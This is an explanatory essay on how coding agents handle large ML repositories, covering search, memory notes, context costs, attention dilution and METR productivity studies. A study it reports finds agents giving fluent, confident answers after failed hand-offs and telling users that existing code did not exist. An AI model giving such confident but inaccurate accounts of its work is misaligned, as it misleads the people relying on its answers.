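Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*, measured how much this matters. They asked four models 720 questions about 15 Python projects, which ranged from about 13,000 to 861,000 lines. Each model answered every question in two setups. In the first, it could query an embedding index, list the repository's structure and read files. In the second, it had no index, and a planning agent could delegate text searches and file reading to a sub-agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the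 answers out of 100, with 70 as the pass mark. Three software engineers checked a sample of 800 answers, and their majority verdict matched Sonnet's in 84% of cases.

| Model | Correct with index | Correct with sub-agent | Cost per correct answer, index | Cost per correct answer, sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.4% | 42.8% | $0.21 | $0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.2% | 44.2% | $1.05 | $1.53 |
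| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 39.7% | $0.18 | $0.86 |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.8% | 58.2% | $0.01 | $0.29 |
| All four | 65.2% | 46.2% | $0.32 | $0.74 |

Every model did better with the index. The overall gap was 19 points, but it would be about 9 without Gemini 3 Flash.

Agents that could delegate to sub-agents were somewhat better at finding code than agents with an index, but coordination problems more than cancelled that advantage. Agents with an index failed 631 times, and in 338 of those runs they never found the right code. Agents that could delegate failed 990 times but missed the right code in only 242 runs, and they misread what they found about half as often. Their extra failures came mainly from the hand-off, which broke down in 414 runs, or 41.8% of their failures. In 91% of those breakdowns the agent still gave a fluent, confident answer. Another 134 runs looped without finishing, compared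 with 18 for the index.

Stronger models may or may not coordinate better, and all four of these are well behind the leading models of late 2026. The agents also ran in general-purpose harnesses from LangChain, a maker of open-source agent software, while commercial coding agents have harnesses that their developers tune to particular models. The study didn't test the simplest alternative, a single agent that searches for itself. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues mention an earlier comparison, *SWE-Explore*, in which agents that explored a repository found the relevant lines better than classical retrieval did.

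Each question also started in a fresh session, so the test could not measure the main benefit of a sub-agent, which is a clean context after hours of work. The index's lead narrowed as repositories got larger, but it was still 13.7 points in the largest.

The test projects never changed, which favours an index, because an index stores the code as it was when last processed. In a real project, if a colleague changes the default schedule from cosine to linear at noon, an index built that morning still returns the cosine version, and nothing in the chunk shows that it is out of date. If the agent calls a function that no longer exists, the crash reveals the mistake, but if it completes a configuration with an obsolete default, training runs to the end on the wrong schedule.

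Embedding all 15 projects cost less than a dollar in total, so money is no obstacle to keeping an index current, but a team has to build and monitor software that detects each change and reprocesses the affected chunks. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises engineers to accept only evidence tied to the repository's current state. Text search meets that standard automatically because it reads the files on disk.

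Experiment records complicate the advice. To explain a run from six weeks ago, an agent needs the version of the code that the run used. A fresh index and the files on disk will both mislead it, because they reflect the current code. The agent can find the right version only if the launch script recorded it.

### Keeping a map of the repository

Liu and colleagues designed AOCI to give the model an overview of the codebase before it searches. A language model writes one line for each file. The line begins with a short tag that encodes the file's layer in the architecture, module, importance, technical features and size. Four brief descriptions then cover what the file does, which files it relates to, its interface and its design decisions. The entry for the file containing `build_scheduler` might record that it builds the learning-rate schedule, relates to the trainer and the base configuration,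 and supports cosine and linear decay with warm-up. When a file changes, the software regenerates only that file's entry.

The map's entries for the most important files are 80 to 150 tokens each, and those for minor files are 20 to 40. If a repository of 1.1 million lines had 200 lines per file and the entries averaged 50 tokens, the map would take up 275,000 tokens, compared with 11 to 22 million for the code. The map would fit in a million-token window and leave about 725,000 tokens for the work.

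Liu and colleagues tested the map on four projects with three language models and six kinds of context, for 2,160 evaluations in all. AOCI came second only to oracle context. They then tried it on 19 tasks in five commercial systems. Work based on the map left no defects in the finished code, while three mainstream agent tools introduced defects in 12 of the tasks and used 4 to 130 times as many tokens.

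These results are strong, but the first two authors work at the company that built AOCI and uses it in its own products. The commercial systems were also business software for education, law and finance, where a file's purpose is fairly stable and easy to state in a line. In an ML project, changing a value in one file can change the effect of another. For example, the map might still describe the experiment file as "lengthens the warm-up of the cosine schedule" after someone switched the base file to linear decay.

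### What it costs to carry a session's history

A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so each request has to include the session's history. Eisele (2026), in *More Context, More Cost?*, works through a session of 20 requests. The first contains 10,000 tokens and each later one adds 10,000 more, so the last contains 200,000 and the session totals 10,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20), or 2.1 million. At GPT-6.1 Sol's price of $2 per million tokens, the input costs $4.20, compared with 40 cents if each token were sent only once. In general, n requests that each add s tokens total s × n(n + 1)/2 tokens, so a session twice as long costs about four times as much.

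Prompt caching reduces the bill by letting the provider reuse the key-value cache of text it has already processed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* documentation lists prices per million tokens of $4 for ordinary input, $5 for text written to the cache, and $0.40 for text read from it. In Eisele's session, 200,000 of the input tokens are sent for the first time and the other 1.9 million are repeats. At these prices the input would cost $8.40 without caching and $1.76 with it.

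The table extends the example to 60 requests. In the version with compaction, a 10,000-token summary replaces the history after every 20 requests. OpenAI doubles the input price of any request above 272,000 tokens. The figures also double the price of cached text in those requests, on the assumption that the same rule applies, as TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* page reports for that newer model. They exclude output.

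| Session | Longest request | Total input | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 requests | 200,000 tokens | 2.1 million tokens | $8.40 | $1.76 |
| 60 requests, full history | 600,000 tokens | 18.3 million tokens | $131.28 | $17.41 |
| 60 requests, two compactions | 210,000 tokens | 7.1 million tokens | $28.44 | $5.70 |

Caching makes a long history affordable, but compaction still cuts the cost by about two-thirds. Caching also doesn't improve accuracy, because the cached text stays in the window.

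The discount covers only text that matches the earlier request exactly from the beginning. If a harness deletes an old command's output from the middle of the history, everything after that point counts as new text. This is a reason to compact rarely and in large steps instead of trimming a little with every request.

Caches also expire, which matters for ML work in particular. TrustList lists a standard retention of 30 minutes for GPT-6.2 Astra. An agent that starts a six-hour training run and waits for the result will lose its cache before it resumes. Reprocessing a 200,000-token history then costs $2, compared with 8 cents to read it from the cache. OpenAI also sells 12-hour retention at twice the storage price.

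### Compaction and the default window in Codex

Compaction begins when a session nears a set length. The model summarizes the goal, the work so far, the decisions and the next step. In the learning-rate task, the summary might list all five places but omit that the launch script applies only to the largest model. The agent would then edit the script for every model, because that restriction would no longer be in its context.

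OpenAI's settings for Codex, its coding agent, show how one large developer weighs this risk against cost. GPT-5.6 Sol accepts 1,050,000 tokens through OpenAI's programming interface, but the default in Codex was 372,000 until July 2026, when OpenAI cut it to 272,000. Some developers worried that the agent would now summarise or drop earlier history sooner, while others doubted that they would notice, according to *OpenAI's Codex Context Cut Puts Enterprise AI Coding Workflows on Notice* on the trade site DevOps.com. OpenAI published no formal rationale, but Thibault Sottiaux, who works on Codex at OpenAI, wrote on X that the larger setting had used up customers' subscription allowances faster than the company intended.

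In August OpenAI let subscribers switch on the full window. 杨 (2026), in *Codex 中 GPT-5.6 Sol 百万上下文放开*, reports that Sottiaux said the default was tuned for both performance and cost, and left the choice to users. Some who chose the full window said one intensive session could use up much of their weekly allowance.

In its next change, on October 12, OpenAI instead raised the default context length for GPT-6.1 Sol from 272,000 tokens to 500,000, with a maximum of 1 million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布GPT-6.1 Sol默认上下文长度从272k提升至500k* (2026). Sottiaux said that the new setting would trigger compaction much less often and work better for tasks that need a lot of detail over a long time. He called it the best balance for the great majority of users and said that OpenAI would keep raising the limit.

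The episode supports both sides in part. OpenAI judged that a quarter of the available window, with compaction, was the better product for most coding, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents need to see everything. But it then presented fewer compactions as an improvement. Price seems to have influenced the default window sizes as much as accuracy did. The July default was exactly the length above which OpenAI charges double, and when the company raised the default in October, it also stopped counting the long-context surcharge against subscriptions.

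### Notes that outlast the window

A file on disk survives compaction and can outlast the session. Teams keep standing instructions in files such as AGENTS.md, which the harness loads into the context at the start of every session. One line there, such as "The plateau callback also changes the learning rate," could solve the running example. The agent can also keep its own notes, recording each place it finds and reading the list back later.

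Standing files grow because adding a line is easier than deciding that an old one is no longer true. A 5,000-token file adds a million tokens of input over 200 requests, most of it irrelevant to the task. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advises developers to revisit their AGENTS.md files to avoid bloated context. An outdated line does more harm than an irrelevant one because the agent is likely to treat it as an instruction.

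*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence on notes that an agent writes itself. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to success. The tasks were shopping, software repair, web research and model development. Whenever the model's context filled up, the system replaced that context, but the model could keep files in a workspace that lasted for the whole task. The training rewarded the model only for completing the task, not for taking notes.

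| Method | Shopping | Software repair | Web research | Model development | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 11.6% | 10.9% | 36.7% | 10.2% | 17.4% |
| Untrained, with an added memory system (Mem0) | 15.6% | 14.8% | 37.5% | 10.9% | 19.7% |
| Trained to compact its context | 97.5% | 19.5% | 50.8% | 24.2% | 48.0% |
| Trained to use files | 97.1% | 26.6% | 55.5% | 38.3% | 54.4% |

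Files did better than learned compaction on every task except shopping, with the largest gain in model development, the task closest to ML engineering. Adding storage to an untrained model barely helped, so the difficulty was mainly in learning what to write and when to read it. A model trained with a single continuation file, which it had to update before each context replacement, averaged 41.8%, below learned compaction. Being able to create and search other files freely therefore accounts for about a third of the method's gain over the untrained model.

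To test whether the notes themselves mattered, the researchers erased the saved files at the first context replacement. The success rate fell by 14.1 percentage points. When they instead replaced the files with notes from a different task, it fell by 11.5 points.

The trained models also improved on outside tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 7.6% to 15.8%. A 9-billion-parameter version rose from 14.8% to 27.6%, ahead of an untrained model from the same family with 122 billion parameters. Part of that gain must come from practice at fixing code, since the training included thousands of repair tasks. On MLE-bench Lite, a set of 22 machine-learning competitions, each model won only one more medal than its untrained version.

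Luo and colleagues tested memory only within a single task, and with models much smaller than the leading ones. Notes on experiments, however, need to remain useful months later, to an agent working on something else. ML-Master 2.0 is an agent that attempts this by distilling lessons from earlier ML tasks for later ones.

### Facts nobody thought to look for

Whoever writes a summary or note must decide what to keep before knowing what will matter. Jarmak proposes keeping the raw record unaltered and treating every summary as a derived copy that software can rebuild. If the agent later needs to know why it limited the launch script to the largest model, it can find the explanation in the stored transcript. Storage is cheap, so there is little reason not to keep the transcript. However, the agent will only check it if it suspects that the summary left something out.

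Keeping everything does not guarantee an accurate picture either. If an agent changes the schedule from cosine to linear halfway through a session, its history contains both schedules, along with conclusions it drew from the old one. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Memory* that agents need an explicit description of the current state, separate from the record of how it came about. Their system keeps a list of what is true now, what the agent still has to find out and what it still has to do. It checks each update against the evidence before accepting it, and steps in when the agent stops making progress. The system beat every other method they tested on four benchmarks with three language models, with relative gains of up to 38% over the strongest rival. The benchmarks include simulated household tasks and diagnosis problems, so the benefit for a training codebase is still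 a guess.

Search has more trouble with facts that nobody knows to search for. Jarmak notes that a file left out at the selection stage is unavailable to every later stage, however capable the model. In Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues' experiment, agents never found the right code in about 12% of runs with an index and 8% with a sub-agent. In 178 of the failed runs, the agent told the user that the code did not exist. Those questions at least named their subject. An engineer who asks why run 140 stopped improving at step 62,000 may suspect the data, and an agent that follows that lead has no reason to search for anything about the learning rate. If the callback were already in its window, the agent would have some chance of noticing the connection.

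An agent can also find such causes by running the program, because measurements do not depend on variable names. If the training loop logs the learning rate, a plot will show it dropping by half at step 62,000, and the agent can then search for the cause. But repeating a large run to get that measurement may take weeks on thousands of processors, so the agent usually has to work with whatever the team logged during the original run. If nobody logged the learning rate, an agent that read the entire repository would learn that the callback could have halved it, but not whether it did.

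## The case that the barrier will last

People who doubt that longer windows or better search will remove the barrier give three main reasons. A model's attention may spread too thinly over a long text for the model to use any one line. Developers may lack the records they would need to train a model for projects that last months. And engineers leave much of what they know unwritten, so neither a longer window nor better search can provide it.

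### How attention thins out

Softmax turns attention scores into weights that add up to one. If the scores are z₁ to z_N, the weight on token i is e^(zᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(z) over all N tokens. The average weight is therefore 1/N, which falls from one ten-thousandth at 10,000 tokens to one millionth at 1 million. Sceptics call this attention dilution, and some conclude that any relevant line must receive less weight as the text around it grows.

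The average attention weight must fall as the context grows, but retrieving one setting from a repository depends on the weight of that one token. If the token's score is higher than all the others by d, and the others are tied, its weight among N tokens is e^d / (e^d + N − 1).

| Tokens in context (N) | Average weight | Weight on the relevant token if d = 10 | d needed for a weight of 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
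| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.69 | 10.0 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.18 | 12.3 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 0.02 | 14.6 |
| 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.002 | 16.9 |
| 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 0.0002 | 19.2 |

With a fixed lead of 10, the token has most of the weight at 10,000 tokens and almost none at a million. Raising the lead by 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100, restores the original weight. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Let's (not) just put things in Context* that, in general, the lead must grow with the logarithm of the length to guarantee a given weight against the worst possible competition. This is only about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in text, but a model's lead doesn't grow this way automatically.

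*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest case that dilution is inevitable. It shows that a trained model with a finite vocabulary can produce only a limited range of attention scores. If δ is the gap between the highest and lowest score and N is the number of tokens, no token's weight can exceed e^δ/N at the usual softmax temperature of 1. As N grows without limit, every weight in every attention head therefore shrinks towards zero.

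The proof is sound, but the length at which it matters depends on δ. Veličković and colleagues measured δ in two of Google's open-weight Gemma models as they read a 4,000-token file of code. The average δ across heads was about 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger. A head with a spread of 5.8 could give no token more than about 0.0003 of its weight at a million tokens. The widest spread in the smaller model was 14.8, which would allow a weight of about 0.72 at that length. In the larger model it was 32.7, enough to put half the weight on one token among more than 100 trillion. A head reaches these maximum weights only if every other token gets the lowest score. These measurements suggest that most heads in these models can't pick one token out of a million, but a few could, and those may be enough if they are the heads that look facts up.

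### Keeping the weight on the right token

Developers can raise the relevant token's lead by multiplying every attention score by a factor that grows with the length of the text. Some Qwen models use a factor of roughly log n / log n_train once a text of n tokens exceeds the training length, n_train. If a model trained on texts of 10,000 tokens reads a million tokens, the factor is 1.5. A lead of 10 becomes 15, and the weight on the relevant token rises from 0.02 to 0.77.

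*Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) builds this adjustment into softmax itself. Each head learns a constant s, and the layer multiplies its scores by s log n. A token whose original score leads by more than 1/s keeps most of the weight however long the text becomes. The change added only 144 parameters to a model with 162 million. Trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, the model could still retrieve a planted fact with reasonable accuracy at about ten times that length.

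The factor can also be too large. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified model in which too little scaling makes all tokens converge on the same representation, while too much makes each token attend only to itself. The right factor in that model grows with log n. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that no single rule fits every model, because the right factor depends on how many tokens score close to the top. In the paper's tests of one Qwen model on texts longer than those it was trained on, factors that grew with the square of log n or slightly faster worked best. In a small GPT model that learned its own factors, they grew roughly with the square root of log n.

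Sparse attention also helps by reducing the number of tokens that compete for attention. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model, selects these tokens with an indexer that takes little compute, according to *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026). Its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, keeps 512 positions in 21 of its 41 global attention layers, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). If the indexer selects the relevant token and that token has a lead of 10 over 512 others, its weight is 0.98 however long the full text is.

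An agent's search has the same effect. If the agent copies the relevant files into a fresh context of 5,000 tokens, a lead of 10 gives a weight of 0.82.

### Similar lines are a bigger problem than long text

These remedies all depend on the right token having the highest score. If a wrong token scores higher, multiplying the scores enlarges its lead, and if two tokens are nearly tied, multiplying does little to separate them. Bansal and colleagues showed that if m other tokens score within Δ of the right one, its weight can't exceed 1/(1 + m·e^(−Δ)). If five other tokens tie with it exactly, the limit is one-sixth, regardless of the text's length.

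Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested directly whether length or competing information makes models fail to retrieve a fact. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text and asked for the code. The surrounding text was either neutral filler, such as random words, or sentences of the same form, some of which gave the river a different code. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters answered almost perfectly with 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, but was usually wrong with competing sentences.

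Liu also measured how much attention weight the eight most relevant heads gave to the right sentence. Across 126,473 trials on five models, this weight explained between 35% and 58% of the variation in how badly each model did, while text length explained at most 8%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model kept working until the weight fell to about 0.35, then failed abruptly. In short texts, nearly all the damage came from sentences that gave another value for the same item, and sentences that shared only the right sentence's format did little harm.

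The experiment used small models and an artificial task, and it didn't test whether altering attention changed the answers. But layered configuration creates the same kind of conflict, because the context holds several values for one setting and only one applies. Two hundred run records with different run numbers may cause less trouble, because each value belongs to a different run. A short context with the same files would contain the same conflict, so the difficulty comes from the project's structure as much as from its size.

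Bansal and colleagues tested models on more realistic material by inserting one-line bugs into OLMo, an open-source language-model project. The bugs included a missing scaling step in the attention calculation, and the surrounding code ranged from 5 to 10,000 lines. Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters found far fewer of the bugs as the code grew. Longer reasoning helped with short extracts but hardly at all with long ones. The researchers explain that a model can use the buggy line in generating each word of its reasoning only in proportion to the attention it gives that line. Since the added code also contained many similar lines, the test doesn't show how much of the decline came from length itself.

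Their remedy was to train the model briefly on the input text. The model reads the text once and stores its keys and values, then makes a few small updates to the parameters that produce its queries. This raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average score by 12.6 percentage points on part of one long-text benchmark and 14.1 on part of another. The text stayed the same length, so the original model had been giving too little attention to material it could have used.

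Dilution also can't explain every failure on long inputs. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) hid all the irrelevant tokens from attention, so those tokens received no weight, and models still did worse. Liu objects that hiding tokens leaves long gaps in the position numbering, which don't occur in training. In Liu's retrieval test, hiding the filler lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving it visible caused no loss. Liu accepts that length may still harm reasoning, since visible blank space lowered scores on a test of general knowledge.

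Dilution is therefore unavoidable for the average attention weight, and for any fixed model given enough text. This does not mean that a model must lose a relevant line at a million tokens, or at ten million. Developers can counter dilution by changing the attention mechanism or by training the model to separate relevant tokens more sharply, so whether dilution alone is a barrier depends on how the model is designed and trained.

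### Records of how long projects unfold

Training the model to focus better may be harder than the formula suggests. *FocuSFT* (2026) argues that dilution also affects learning. If a model gives little attention to the relevant part of a long training example, it learns little about using that part, and it may never learn to focus sharply. The paper proposes a fine-tuning method to correct this. A developer also needs suitable examples, and sceptics doubt that enough exist.

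This argument arose in 2025 as an objection to forecasts that AI would soon outperform the best human programmers. To run a six-month project, a model would have to reason over its code, experiment logs, feedback and background reading, perhaps a million tokens even after summarising. Proponents accept that search, summaries and sparse attention could in principle make this possible, much as people manage with a small working memory. But they think a model has to learn when to search and what to keep, and that it can learn this only from records of whole workflows, meaning the full sequence of inputs, attempts, results and feedback that led to a finished product.

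Records of how researchers make decisions during long projects are rare. A public repository might show a learning rate of 0.0003 but not the eleven values the team tried first, or the loss curve that made them give up on 0.001. Training only on finished projects therefore teaches a model what researchers chose but little about how they chose it. People who expect the barrier to last also doubt that short examples can fill the gap, just as training on three-word phrases would not teach a model to write paragraphs. They conclude that AI companies will have to pay people to record long projects, which could delay progress by years or even decades.

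The obvious way to get the missing records is to generate them with a model, but sceptics argue that a model can't produce good examples of work it can't do. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) describes using a language model to write a plausible history of how an agent might have built each of about 300,000 public repositories. This partly avoids the problem, because working backwards from a finished project is easier than doing it. But the histories total 4 billion tokens, or about 13,000 per repository, which is far short of a record of months of work. The model also has to invent any failed attempt that left no trace in the finished code.

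Pull requests preserve more of the real history. A pull request is a proposed change to a project, usually with a description and reviewers' comments, and later ones often fix or extend earlier ones. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) reports turning sequences of pull requests from nine large repositories into training data. An agent worked through up to five linked pull requests, carrying its own code from each stage to the next, so a mistake in the first could cause problems in the third. The model GLM-4.6 compared each result with the developers' actual change, and the researchers discarded attempts that scored below 0.8 out of 1.

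The resulting examples averaged 85,000 tokens and 116 tool calls. Training GLM-4.6 on only 239 of them raised its score on Toolathlon, a test of long tasks with many tools, by 47% relative to its earlier score. The 239 examples total about 20 million tokens, which is roughly the higher estimate for the size of an average repository in Becker and colleagues' trial. If a few hundred good examples can have that much effect, sceptics may be overestimating how many a developer needs. The same model did the work, judged it and then learned from it, with the real pull requests as the outside standard. This also weakens the claim that a model can't help to produce its own training examples.

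Pull requests still leave out much of ML work. A researcher who spends a month on an idea that fails may never submit a pull request, and a merged one seldom includes the logs of the runs that justified the change.

Agents' own sessions are a third source, which grows as people use the agents. The harness can save every file an agent opened, every command it ran and every error it met. *TrajLong* (2026) describes compiling logged search and coding sessions into long training examples, in which a model must find evidence, combine several pieces of it or track how a state changed over time. After training on these examples, models with 14 billion and 30 billion parameters improved at long-context reasoning, search, tool use and coding. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) likewise argues for training on everything an agent sees as it works, because most earlier training taught skills such as finding code and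 editing it separately.

Kim (2026), in *The Conversations Beneath the Code*, objects that training on agents' logs mostly reinforces what models already do, and that the logs contain little of what experts do differently. This is a fair concern about habits such as stopping a search too early, which a model would share with the agent it learned from. Training only on successful sessions reduces the problem, and reinforcement learning can reduce it further. For example, Luo, Mao and colleagues trained a small model to keep notes without giving it human examples of good notes. But reinforcement learning needs a result that software can check fairly quickly, so it is much less practical for a research project whose success becomes clear only after six months.

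Splitting up the work avoids part of the problem. If a six-month project can be divided into two hundred tasks of a day or less, a model can learn most of them from short records. But someone still has to choose the tasks and notice when the plan is wrong, which may require several months of results. So the shortage of long records may matter more for directing research than for the engineering within it.

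Progress since 2025 also counts against the strongest form of the argument. Kim cites early measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, in which leading models completed fewer than 10% of tasks that take a person over four hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the months to February, says that even an expanded set of tasks was nearly too easy for the newest models and that METR would need longer ones. Companies may have privately bought or recorded long workflows since then, in which case the shortage was real but temporary.

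Kim's own proposal also suggests that the obstacles are a matter of money and time. Kim would record senior engineers as they work and ask them, within half an hour, to watch the recording and explain their decisions. A four-hour session would cost about $1,000, so 10,000 sessions would cost about $10 million. Kim also proposes fictional companies in which real engineers, designers and managers work together on projects of one to three weeks, and estimates that developers could collect such data within 12 to 18 months. Nobody has yet shown that the data would improve a model as much as Kim hopes, and three weeks is well short of six months.

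### What engineers know but don't write down

Kim thinks the most important missing material is conversation between people. For example, an engineer might have to set up Airflow, a program that schedules computing jobs, in a new data centre region. Some of the settings are in the code. Others, such as the size of each machine, can be found only by inspecting the running system, and the rest may be known only to the team that recently enlarged the cluster. The setup will work if the engineer heard about that change in a meeting and tells the agent. Otherwise, the agent will probably assume that the documented settings are still correct.

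Becker and colleagues found signs of this problem in a trial METR ran in early 2025. They recruited 16 experienced open-source developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each one. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

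Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their projects very well, the AI's output was often unreliable, the repositories were large and complex, and the AI lacked knowledge that the developers had never written down.

The evidence on size comes mainly from developers' reports. One said the AI had made odd changes elsewhere in the code, which took time to find and remove. Another thought its failed edits were related to the size of the file. Becker and colleagues point out that earlier trials found AI saved time on small, new projects, while the repositories in their own trial averaged over 1.1 million lines and were about ten years old. But a large repository sometimes made the AI more useful. One developer said Cursor had found a testing function in the project that they hadn't known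 about.

Two developers described problems with unwritten knowledge. One compared the AI to a new contributor and complained that it “doesn't pick the right location to make the edits”. Another explained that the maintainers knew what data their code would handle, and therefore that one odd-looking line had to stay for the sake of older versions. The model didn't know the data, and the developer found such background very hard to give it.

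These reports make both explanations plausible, but the trial can't show how much of the slowdown each one caused. Becker and colleagues randomised access to AI but did not vary repository size. Comparing their result with earlier trials doesn't settle this, because those trials also had different developers, tasks and tools. Size is also hard to separate from familiarity, since people who have maintained a large project for years work quickly without help. In the trial, AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best. An experiment to isolate size would have to give comparable developers similar tasks in small and large repositories, with and without AI. An experiment to isolate unwritten knowledge could have maintainers write down everything relevant before some of the tasks and see whether the AI then did better.

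Becker and colleagues warn against settling on one cause. When Willison suggested that developers needed more practice with the tools, Nate Rush, who ran the trial with Becker, replied that some earlier studies had found gains among people with no more experience than the trial's developers. Rush thought that at least five factors probably contributed and that the team couldn't rule out at least nine others.

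### The second METR study

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 and reported on it the following February. It collected data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories (METR, 2026). Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The others came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer.

| Group | Estimated change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
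|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include no change, and METR considers the results unreliable for other reasons too. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people. Some developers ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent was running, so they had trouble saying how long each task took.

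The missing people and tasks were probably those AI helped most, so METR thinks the true time savings were larger than the estimates. Based on conversations with developers, it also believes AI was probably speeding them up by early 2026. METR has no reliable figure for the size of the gain, and developers' own impressions are weak evidence because they were so wrong in the first trial.

The second study gives little support to the idea that large repositories set a lasting limit on AI's usefulness. If size were the main obstacle, the new group, with its smaller projects, should have gained more than the returning developers. The estimated gain was larger for the returning developers, though the intervals overlap so much that the difference may be chance. The returning developers presumably still had as much unwritten knowledge of their projects as before. If their work really did speed up,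 the AI tools of late 2025 were useful even without that knowledge. The tools may have found more of the context themselves, or the developers may have become better at supplying it.

### What no window can supply

A fact that is missing from the repository may still be available somewhere else. The table gives examples from ML projects.

| What the agent needs to know | Where the answer is | How the agent could get it |
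|---|---|---|
| How much memory each machine in a new region has | In the running system | Run a command |
| Why the team enlarged the cluster last Tuesday | In messages or a meeting | Read the messages or a transcript |
| Why an odd-looking line has to stay | In a maintainer's memory | Ask, then record the answer in a comment or test |
| The learning rate late in an old run that nobody logged | Possibly nowhere | Repeat the run, if the code and data survive |
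| Whether the team would accept slower training for simpler code | The team has not decided | Ask the team to decide |

A longer context window would not help with any of these by itself, but ordinary changes in how people work would address the first three. Teams can let agents inspect the cluster and read project messages, and can keep transcripts of design meetings. They can turn a maintainer's warning into an automated test, which will catch the mistake even if the agent never reads the warning. Some of what agents miss can be handled this way. Becker and colleagues found early evidence that agents working alone in these repositories often got the core functionality right but broke style rules and left out documentation or tests. A project can write down most of those requirements.

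Recording more messages and meetings would capture private and confidential material, and people may speak less freely if they know a machine is keeping a transcript. Maintainers also won't think to explain everything, because much of what they know after five years on a project seems too obvious to mention. An agent that asks a good question when it meets an odd-looking line of code may do better than one that relies on a complete manual.

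Experienced engineers who join a team also lack its unwritten knowledge, such as what was said in a recent meeting, and they learn it by asking colleagues and making mistakes. Agents can do the same if they save what they learn in notes, which makes much of this problem contingent too.

The last two rows of the table are harder. A model can't read a measurement that nobody took, or the reasons of a colleague who left without explaining them. It may be able to infer the answer from other evidence, or run a new experiment if the team has the resources. Nobody can yet record a preference that the team hasn't settled. As agents do more of the work, their logs will preserve more of its history, but for projects already under way, the logs won't explain the choices people made before logging began.

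## How much of its context window a model can use

Code, configuration files and logs are written down, so a long enough window can hold them, but a model can't necessarily use everything in its window. A model that finds a planted sentence in a million tokens may still overlook a bug in 60,000. Published scores for the same model often disagree, mainly because the tests use very different tasks.

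### What the tests ask a model to do

The simplest test hides one sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks the model to find it. In an example that nrehiew quotes, the sentence "The special magic number for XXX is 12345" appears in an essay about start-ups. The question repeats the needle's wording and nothing else in the essay resembles it, so the model only has to match a phrase. Leading models now do this so well that you can learn little about them from their scores.

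RULER extends the needle-in-a-haystack test with more needles, decoys, and tasks that involve tracing or counting. In one task, a variable is set equal to a second variable, which is set equal to a third, and the model has to follow the chain back to a number. In another, it has to name the most common word in a long list. Each step is easy, but the model has to do a great many of them without a mistake.

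NoLiMa removes the wording shared by the question and the relevant text. For example, the question might be which character has been to Helsinki, when the text says only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. Hong and colleagues point out that 72.4% of NoLiMa's questions need outside knowledge of this kind, so a wrong answer may result from missing knowledge as well as from the length of the text.

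MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) tests whether a model can tell similar items apart. In a long conversation, a user makes nearly the same request several times, and the model has to repeat one of the responses, for example the second poem about tapirs. One language model wrote all the poems, so their style doesn't help identify the right one. The hardest common version has eight of these similar items, called needles. The score is the average of how much of the right text each answer reproduces, so a score of 96% doesn't mean that 4% of the answers were wrong. A wrong poem can still get a little credit for words it shares with the right one.

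GraphWalks gives the model a graph, written as a long list of links between randomly named points. In the breadth-first version, the model starts at one point and works outwards along the links. In the parents version, it lists every point that links directly to a given one. The score is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of listed points that are right and recall R is the share of right points that the model lists. Longer inputs contain larger graphs, which makes the problem harder.

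Each test has a rough equivalent in ML engineering.

| Test | Similar job in an ML project |
|---|---|
| Single needle | Finding a setting by its exact name |
| RULER's tracing task | Following a value through several assignments |
| NoLiMa | Recognising that "decay" refers to the learning-rate schedule |
| MRCR | Picking out the third of eight nearly identical runs |
| GraphWalks, parents | Listing everything that calls a function |
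| GraphWalks, breadth-first | Working out what a change could affect several files away |
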